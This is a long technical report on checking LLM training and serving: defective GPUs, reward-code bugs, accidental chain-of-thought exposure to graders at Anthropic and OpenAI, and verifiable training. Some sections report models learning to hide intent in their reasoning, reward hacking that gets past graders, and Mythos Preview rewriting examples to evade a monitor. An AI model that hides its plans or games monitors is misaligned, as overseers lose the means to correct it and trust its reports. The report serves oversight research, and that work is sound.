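In one of ByteDance's cases, the loss spiked and engineers restarted training from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The second run spiked similarly, which suggested a problem in the code or data. The third and fourth runs were normal. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 then spiked at different steps.

This irregular pattern made the engineers suspect the hardware. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective. The pattern alone would not have proved this, because a data race can also cause intermittent errors. If the engineers had stopped investigating after the two normal runs, they might have blamed the spikes on chance and continued training on the defective GPU.

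Silent corruption can also cause a crash that points to correct code. In a mixture-of-experts model, the program counted how many tokens each expert should receive and separately built a table of which token went where. A defective GPU built the table wrongly, and the program stopped a few lines later with an error about mismatched shapes. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs in such cases.

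Repeating the run until the error returns becomes impractical when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if an error shows up in the loss once in 10,000 steps, finding the faulty GPU this way takes 2.9 times as much computing as the entire training run.

### How SDCHunter finds the GPU

ByteDance's SDCHunter replays the work that caused the problem and compares GPUs that should produce identical results. It first looks for a group of suspect machines, so that training can resume, and finds the individual GPU later.

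1. It returns to a recent checkpoint and splits the data-parallel groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model, into two halves. Both halves train on identical data.
2. Whenever one pipeline stage passes a tensor to the next, the program computes a hash of it. If the two halves' hashes match after the first stage but differ after the second, a GPU in the second stage of one half has probably made an error.
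3. Two conflicting results don't show which half is wrong. If necessary, a third copy on spare healthy machines settles the question.
4. SDCHunter removes the suspicious group's machines, and the run resumes on the others from the last verified checkpoint.
5. The suspicious group and a healthy group then replay the faulty step offline. This time the program hashes the intermediate tensors in every layer. The first one that differs reveals which kernel and which GPU produced the error.
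6. Engineers run hardware diagnostics on that GPU. If it passes, they replay the same work many times until the error returns.

The earliest mismatch is the best evidence of where the error began, because after the next all-reduce every GPU in the affected half has the corrupted gradient.

SDCHunter starts with so few hashes because more detailed monitoring is slow. In ByteDance's measurements, hashing only the tensors that GPUs exchange increased the running time by 4.3%, hashing after every layer by 37%, and hashing after every kernel by 684%. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors under it, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

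On 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter slowed training by less than 4%. In production, the first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and the run resumes within an hour. Finding the individual GPU takes less than another hour and does not delay training. ByteDance says the tool has handled 40 incidents, and that offline debugging used to take several days.

SDCHunter found every confirmed defective GPU in ByteDance's comparison, but this result is partly circular if the tool helped to find them. A test with artificial errors is more informative. SDCHunter caught 91% of them, after an average of three steps, whereas monitoring the loss caught 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

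The method works only if training is deterministic. Otherwise, rounding alone could give two healthy halves different hashes, and every comparison would raise an alarm. Comparing losses instead of hashes would not solve this problem, because in one experiment, going from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. ByteDance keeps its deterministic settings on during ordinary training, so a replay uses the same kernels and communication order as the original run. It measured a step time change of less than 0.01% and a 70% reduction in debugging time.

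### Checking while the run continues

SDCHunter starts only after a warning sign, and most of the incidents that Aegis found had none. Aegis checks for errors during normal training in two ways.

Aegis checks a matrix multiplication by calculating the sum of each output row in two ways. Suppose the row (1, 2) multiplies a matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The output is (19, 22), which sums to 41. Aegis can also add up each row of the matrix first, which gives 11 and 15, and then compute 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If a defective GPU returned (19, 30), the output would sum to 49, which doesn't match the 41 from the second calculation. Rounding the output to BF16 would hide small errors, so Aegis sums the FP32 values that the tensor cores produce before rounding.

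The other method uses the activations that many runs recompute in the backward pass to save memory. On a healthy GPU with deterministic kernels, the recomputed values match the originals bit for bit, so Aegis compares their hashes. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it also covers operations other than matrix multiplication and attention.

When a row sum looks suspicious, Aegis repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for other pipeline stages. It checks only a sample of the row sums, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%. ByteDance removed defective GPUs as Aegis found them, and the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. Aegis missed at least one defective GPU, whose error occurred outside the layers it monitored. It also caught a software bug that made a kernel write past the end of an array.

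### How much damage training can absorb

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured how faulty machines harm training. The Amazon researchers took 15 machines that had failed the company's production tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and ran the same deterministic training on both, so any difference came from the hardware.

The researchers first copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, which prevented errors from building up. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. An error this small can change the gradient's direction by at most 3 degrees, so a small step of plain gradient descent would still lower the loss.

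Ma and colleagues next let the errors build up over 2,500 steps of pretraining a model with the same design as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The loss curves were nearly identical to those from the healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. On most machines they drifted at a similar rate, even though some machines made far more errors than others. One machine made no errors until about step 450, and its weights then drifted quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly push training onto a different path. A harmless change in rounding can do the same, so drift alone doesn't show that the model is worse.

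They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks on each of the 15 faulty machines, producing 90 models. Of these, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy machine's model. Another 60 gave some different answers, but none scored more than 2.8 percentage points below the healthy model. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed the scores by up to 3.7 points. The other two models, both from the same machine, scored zero on tasks where the healthy models scored 91% and 87%. For at least one of them, the loss spiked near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Two other machines had spikes in the middle of training on the same task, and their models recovered.

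These experiments probably overstate the harm from a single bad GPU in one respect, because the faulty machine did all the work. In a large data-parallel run, averaging dilutes an error in one rank's gradient, unless the error is a NaN. The experiments may understate the harm in other respects, because the pretraining test was short and all the machines had defects that Amazon's tests could detect.

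Tyagi and colleagues simulated longer-lasting faults in 7,664 complete training runs of small GPT-2 models, each with one defective GPU out of 16. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a normal score for predicting text. Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer made no measurable difference, while more frequent ones could make the model worse or stop training. In BF16, 6% of the smaller model's runs finished without crashing but with a changed score. Some models with a normal score still did worse on two language tests. The percentages depend on which faults the team chose to simulate, so they don't measure how often real defects do damage.

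The size of an error also doesn't reliably predict its effect. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found that corruption can resemble harmless noise or make training diverge.

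If a team discovers a defective GPU late, the model may still be usable, but a normal loss curve doesn't prove it. The safest choice is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault. If that would discard too much work, the team can at least compare the test scores of checkpoints from before and after the fault began.

### A bad machine and an 18-year-old bug

Hardware faults are even harder to recognize when a software bug causes similar symptoms at the same time. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes such a case at OpenAI, though it involved a faulty CPU in Rockset, a search system that ChatGPT uses, rather than a GPU in a training run.

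Rockset kept crashing when a function returned to an invalid address. In some crashes the address was zero, and in others the stack pointer, a register that tracks the program's place in its working memory, was off by 8 bytes. The engineers assumed all the crashes had one cause. They ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They also ruled out the code that handles exceptions (C++'s mechanism for reporting errors) because some crashes happened in code that used no exceptions.

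OpenAI's engineers made progress when they stopped studying individual crashes and collected data on all of them. ChatGPT wrote a script that sorted every saved crash from the previous year by type. The crashes with a misplaced stack pointer all came from one region and had a clear starting date, and the engineers traced them to a single physical machine. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault, but these crashes stopped once OpenAI removed the machine.

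The remaining crashes all happened while the program was handling exceptions. The crashes that had seemed to rule out exception handling as the cause had come from the bad machine. The cause was a race condition that had been in GNU libunwind, a widely used library, for more than 18 years. While restoring the program's state, the library read data from memory that it had just released. The operating system could overwrite that data if it interrupted the program between two particular instructions.

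This gap lasted about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Rockset received an interruption about every 0.01 seconds of CPU time, so each exception had roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a crash. But an overloaded machine could produce 10,000 exceptions per second, enough for a crash about every three hours. OpenAI switched to another library and sent a fix to libunwind's developers. It also began recording the CPU's registers in its crash logs and reusing virtual machines instead of replacing them, which makes repeated crashes on the same hardware easier to notice.

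## Checking what the reward code sees

Training can go wrong even when every chip and kernel works correctly, if the code that scores the model's output rewards the wrong thing. The optimizer then makes the model better at something its developers didn't want.

### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People compared four continuations of the same passage and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to maximize

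R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. This penalty keeps the model close to ordinary language. Without it, the model tends to drift into incoherent text that the reward model scores highly.

While reorganizing the code, OpenAI's team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Some invented numbers show why the combination was worse:

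| Continuation | r | Penalty | Correct reward: r − penalty | Reward reversed: −r + penalty | Penalty reversed too: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and kind | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Fluent and hostile | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The correct reward favors the kind text, and reversing the whole reward favors gibberish. With both reversals, the penalty works normally again but r is still reversed, so hostile, fluent text gets the highest reward. OpenAI's model kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward the lowest human ratings. OpenAI had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

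The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. With such a mechanism, the people rating the samples could have stopped the training.

This program would have passed most of the checks in earlier sections. Its gradients were correct for the reward it computed, so a parallel run would have matched a single-GPU run, and a replay would have reproduced the same bad model. If the program logged the reversed reward, the reward curve would have risen as it does in a normal run. A more useful test runs two texts, one clearly better than the other, through the entire reward calculation and checks that the better one gets the higher total.

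Anthropic made a comparable mistake in 2026 with training examples instead of a reward. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's August account in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The examples showed a model misbehaving and then reporting what it had done, and the model being trained was supposed to learn only the reporting. A bug gave all of the model's turns a weight of 1, so training taught the misbehavior too. At this stage, when given the start of a harmful text, the model continued it about twice as often as Claude Mythos Preview had at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty data, and this run produced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

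### Why developers avoid scoring the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* presents reading it as a promising way to oversee these models. A person or another model can look for signs in the reasoning that the model intends to cheat. OpenAI had found that models discovered more complex and less obvious ways to cheat as reinforcement learning grew, and it doubted that people could keep up by checking the results by hand.

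A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model has not learned to make it look good. Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts at programming tasks and writes down its plan to cheat in 60 of them. If the reward function receives only the finished programs, all 100 attempts are rewarded the same way, whether or not the plan was written down. If it also receives the reasoning and lowers the score for a stated plan, only the 40 attempts without one keep their full reward. Training may then make the model cheat less, or cheat just as often without writing about it.

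OpenAI saw the second outcome in experiments. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes the company's report that directly optimizing the chain of thought can improve performance in the short run, but does not remove all misbehavior and can teach a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

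Reinforcement learning changes the reasoning even when the reasoning isn't scored, because the optimizer makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including those before the answer. Developers try to ensure only that the score doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads.

### The leak at Anthropic

Anthropic intended not to train on the chain of thought, and in December 2025 it updated its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still refrained from doing so (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error occurred in office tasks, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and technical problems. It also affected the training of Claude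 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This was not the first such error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a separate error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to scoring in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid it.

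More cases turned up later. In its August report, Anthropic said it had repeatedly believed that it had removed almost all the leaks, then found others. The report also revised the figures:

| Model | Earlier figure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | affected, no separate figure | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | affected, but less than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |
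| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none | 2.7% |

The August estimates count episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why some are lower than the earlier ones. thezvi describes them as lower bounds.

Showing the model's reasoning to the reward code matters only if the reasoning can change the score. For example, a program that compares one cell of a spreadsheet with the right answer ignores any other text it receives. In the comments on GreaterWrong's copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that the leak was harmless because the affected tasks had checkable results. Another replied that a reward model could easily penalize a stated plan to cheat, even if it was mainly meant to judge whether the task was complete. Anthropic's April report supports the reply, because it says that preference models, which score text by learned human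 preferences, received the reasoning in some cases.

### Whether it changed the models

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the leak had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning had risen from about 0% to 3.8%. On a similar internal test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than an earlier Opus model, depending on the setup.

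According to thezvi, Anthropic believed by August that the leak had substantially reduced how much a monitor could learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning. It based this on SHADE-Arena. It saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model did.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8, cited in a comment on the Redwood post, complicate this. Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, but the reduction made no significant difference to results on SHADE-Arena or a separate set of monitoring tests. However, Opus 4.8 was worse than other recent Claude models at controlling its reasoning on request, which is good for monitoring. These models also differ in size, data and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the leak. Isolating it would require two training runs that differ only in what the reward code receives.

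### Redwood's criticism

Redwood objects more to Anthropic's procedures than to the damage to these models. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the small error in Opus 4.6 so that the same kind of mistake could not happen again. It estimates that finding the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training in about two weeks. Its guess at the cause, which it calls wild speculation, is that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

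Redwood also gives reasons not to overstate the leak's importance. Anthropic's argument that its models were safe did not rely heavily on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority, and Redwood thinks the company takes more care with measures it does rely on. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he does not think the leaks are the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in its ordinary output, which the reward code is supposed to score, and this could put the same pressure on its hidden reasoning.

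Anthropic largely accepts the point about procedures. It says the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview, including this one, posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but that they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models."

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI later found that it had made the same mistake.

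### The scan at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, language models whose scores help set the reward, had received the reasoning of models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's evidence. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects such exposure and found the errors by running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

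OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect on how well a monitor could use the reasoning. It had three kinds of evidence:

- **Scores.** OpenAI compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions.
- **Monitorability.** A measure of how useful the reasoning is to a monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
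- **Deliberate exposure.** In separate experiments, OpenAI let graders score the reasoning on purpose. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the error had in any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. His remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect.

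Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those attempts. The penalty would then apply to 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so comparing their scores would not reveal the penalty. The monitorability measure could also stay the same if the model stopped mentioning this one subject and otherwise reasoned as before.

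Redwood suggests that a leading model's training run might contain 10 trillion tokens. Fifteen in a million of those tokens could be more reinforcement learning than researchers have used in most published studies of how models learn to hide their reasoning. OpenAI knows the real amount but treats it as a trade secret. Its staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

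The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed signs of dangerous goals. He thinks a monitor would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do something harmful, because it would have to reason about the action. The more serious problem would be losing evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI answered his most important questions in the post before publishing it, but he says it would still not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting only favorable results.

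### Reading random samples

The simplest check is to read exactly what the reward code receives. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Redwood suggests reading 100 samples. The table shows what that would achieve at several rates.

| Share of episodes | Example | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
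|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April figure | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August figure | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

A random sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 8% of episodes and almost certainly miss one that affects 0.01%. Redwood says a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error in Opus 4.6. The August figures weaken that claim, because if the error affected only 0.2% of that model's episodes, a sample of 100 would probably have missed it.

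Sampling each kind of task separately works better than sampling the whole run. Anthropic's larger error was confined to certain tasks, and a team that read a few inputs from every task would find such a fault even if the affected task made up a tiny share of training. Redwood also suggests paying more attention to the end of training, which may have a disproportionate effect on the model's behavior. The person reading the samples has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, since the input may otherwise look normal.

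A computer can do much of this reading. One commenter on Redwood's post points out that software teams routinely run automatic tests before they deploy code, and that such a test could cover this case. For example, it could put a random string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. This would work for any task, however rare, but it would miss a summary of the reasoning that left the string out. Rules that a tool learns from earlier runs would be less dependable, because those runs may have had the same leak.

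### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood's other check tests whether the reasoning affects the score. An engineer changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and scores both versions. If the grader is deterministic, any difference between the scores proves that the reasoning reached the grader.

Many graders score the same input slightly differently each time, so the engineer has to compare averages. Suppose each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point on a 10-point scale. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of √(2/100), or about 0.14 points, so a consistent shift of half a point would stand out.

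A rare effect is much harder to find this way. If the grader deducts 10 points for a remark that appears in 0.1% of episodes, the average changes by only 0.01 points. Reducing the standard error to even half that size would take about 80,000 pairs. If the engineer instead writes the remark into the reasoning, every pair tests the full 10-point deduction. The most useful statements to test are those that matter most to a monitor, such as a plan to cheat, a guess that the task is a test, or a wish to avoid oversight.

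Reading the inputs can reveal a leak that has not yet affected any score. Changing the reasoning shows whether a leak has created an incentive to hide something, but this check can pass despite a leak if the engineer never tries the kind of statement that the grader penalizes.

The safest design removes the reasoning before any task-specific code runs, so the author of a new task can't accidentally expose it. Webull, a brokerage that also publishes news, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to reduce the share of affected episodes to below 0.1%. If they succeed, a random sample of 100 episodes would have less than a 10% chance of including a leak.

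### When the inputs are right but the score is wrong

A reward function that receives only the answer can still reward bad behavior, as happened when AI systems exploited flaws in kernel tests. Before training, Anthropic checks its tasks for loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It has found and fixed many problems this way, but it has not measured how many it misses. Some faulty tasks still got into Mythos Preview's training.

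An automatic monitor also reads episodes during training. When Anthropic tested a key part of it on realistic examples of reward hacking, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. In the examples it missed, the model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. When Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite the detectable examples and see the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40% of them fell below that threshold.

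Anthropic does not use the monitor's verdict as a reward because doing so would train the model to evade the monitor, much as scoring the model's reasoning can train it to hide its plans. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks and added a classifier modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some tasks stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

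### Leaks that outlast the fix

Correcting the reward code protects the next run but does not change a model that has already trained on the faulty scores. Developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with the mislabeled examples, but they must repeat most of the training if the leak lasted that long. If nobody notices the leak until after release, going back is too late for the released model.

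The effects can also pass to later models. Anthropic starts reinforcement learning from a model trained on the written reasoning of earlier Claude models, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones. If an older model learned to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning, its successor may do the same, even though the reward code never had access to the successor's reasoning. A team that discovers a leak therefore has to identify the later models that learned from the affected one and test those too.

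## Verifying how the finished model was trained and how it is served

A developer that finds a training error can trace it through its own records. A buyer, auditor or regulator usually has only the model's answers and the developer's account of how it made the model. They may want to know whether the model answering their requests is the one the developer tested, and whether the developer trained it as claimed.

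### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Even an honest provider can serve a model that performs worse than it did in testing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in load balancing on August 29 raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others.
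- On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting on its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, and some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a bug in XLA, the compiler for TPUs. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes that it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

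### How the likeliest token disappeared

Claude picks each token at random according to its probability. To avoid nonsense, the program considers only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. Finding these tokens requires sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the k largest numbers quickly but may make mistakes among the smaller ones.

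In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but XLA can run some operations in FP32 because the TPU's vector unit handles that format natively. Two steps could therefore get different results for which token was most likely. For example, suppose the top token's probability is 0.4012 in FP32, which rounds to 0.4004 in BF16. If one step sets the cutoff at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below the cutoff.

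On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. If that token had a probability of 0.9, the program would choose among tokens that shared the remaining 0.1.

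The bug appeared or disappeared depending on things unrelated to top-k, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug was probably erratic because a compiler optimizes neighboring operations together, so changing one can alter the machine code for another. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

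Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12. It later did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was no longer as slow as it had been, and moved some other operations to FP32.

The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and partly because they were too noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions, a fault in 0.8% of requests affects about eight answers. Even if all eight became wrong, the score would drop by 0.8 points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that scores 80%. User reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed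 evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, since a test on a separate server cannot detect a routing error.

### Checking a served model from outside

Many companies serve open models such as Llama, and a customer can compare their answers with those of the published weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference. A deviation alone does not prove cheating, because honest providers also choose their own temperature, system prompt and software, usually without documenting them, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes. A dishonest provider can send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found output-based checks unreliable against this practice and against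 models stored in fewer bits.

Recreating an answer bit for bit is a stricter test. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds this possible on NVIDIA GPUs without slowing the service, if the kernels use no floating-point atomic operations. The provider has to record details such as the GPU model, the exact weights, the parallel layout and the contents of whole batches. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because software can imitate its rounding. *Hawkeye* reproduced tensor-core products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly on a CPU. Such imitation is slow, but the auditor only needs to check a small random sample of answers.

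An exact replay, with the same chips, compiler and batch, might still have missed Anthropic's top-k bug, because it could have dropped the same token and matched the faulty answer. A replay on a CPU would have revealed the bug.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Hatta notes that publishing the weights, code and data is not enough to let anyone confirm that the code and data produced the weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two correct runs with different starting weights end with different, equally valid parameters, so an auditor has to follow the developer's own run rather than train the model again from new random weights.

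*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes the basic method. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the auditor picks some of the segments between them and reruns those with the same data. If the developer publishes a hash of every checkpoint as training proceeds, it cannot later change the checkpoints without being detected.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the most complete example so far, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that they trained on 400 billion tokens. Their company, Gensyn, released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. The replay does the work of all 48 original GPUs one after another and adds their gradients in the original order.

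At the original speed, one H100 would need about 20 minutes for a typical step and more than three years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. A single auditor's spot checks would probably miss a small change. The run has about 810 segments of 100 steps, so replaying ten at random would find a single altered segment only 1.2% of the time. If a tenth of the segments were altered, the chance of finding at least one would be 65%. A developer may need only a few training examples to hide a backdoor, a secret behavior that a particular input triggers.

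### When honest machines disagree

Replay is difficult when the auditor has different hardware, because even honest results differ in their last bits. *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* both allow for small differences, but this tolerance also leaves room for small dishonest changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that researchers have forged training records that pass proof-of-learning, an earlier method that compares weights approximately.

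Srivastava and colleagues instead train in a higher precision than the model needs and round the results. If the developer's GPU computes 1.4999 and the auditor's computes 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The developer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. With these records, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models.

Gensyn fixes the order of additions in every sum and makes all chips match the behavior of the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so Gensyn's software makes NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs do the same. Its kernels run much slower than the hardware allows, and the run used only about 5% of the GPUs' peak speed.

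*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for MXFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. Products of these numbers have few significant bits, so an FP32 total can often hold their sum without rounding. The order of addition then makes no difference, just as 256, 1 and 1 add up to 258 in FP32 in any order. CertiSum checks in advance whether a sum will fit without rounding, and uses a slower, exact method if it can't guarantee that. AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical bits for 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model. The method made each step take 12–61% longer at the larger input sizes, but was still faster than training in BF16.

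A defective GPU can make an honest developer appear to have cheated, even if the replay uses identical arithmetic. If a chip made one wrong calculation during the run, an exact replay of that step on a healthy chip would not match. A 2026 proposal discussed below assumes between 100 and 1,000 such errors in 10 million GPU-hours. At the rate measured with ByteDance's Aegis system, there would be only about five, but the developer would still have to explain each one.

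### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

An auditor with little computing power can pay two companies to train the same model and compare their results. If they disagree, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, show how to find out which one is wrong without repeating the training. For a run of 100,000 steps, it could work like this:

1. Each company sends hashes of 20 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. The referee finds the first one that differs.
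2. The companies rerun those 5,000 steps and send hashes from every 250 steps, then from about every 13, then from every step. In total, each repeats just over 5% of the training.
3. For the first step that differs, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation.
4. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree, checks its inputs and, if necessary, computes it again.

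The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The result is reliable if at least one company is honest, but not if both cheat in the same way. Honest companies must also get bit-identical results, which Arun and colleagues achieved only for FP32 training on a single GPU.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Replaying training exposes the data and weights to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof hides the training examples, gradients and optimizer state. The auditor sees hashes of the starting and final models, the data and the training policy, and learns whether the run obeyed that policy.

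Existing proofs of this kind are slow and use a form of exact whole-number arithmetic. The developer has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving the actual BF16 and FP32 operations, including their rounding. The developer would publish hashes of the training specification, data and starting weights before the run, and of selected results during every step. An auditor's device would separately hash the traffic between machines. The auditor would choose which numbers to check only after these records were final. The developer would then rerun the part of the training that produced those numbers and prove that they followed from the recorded inputs.

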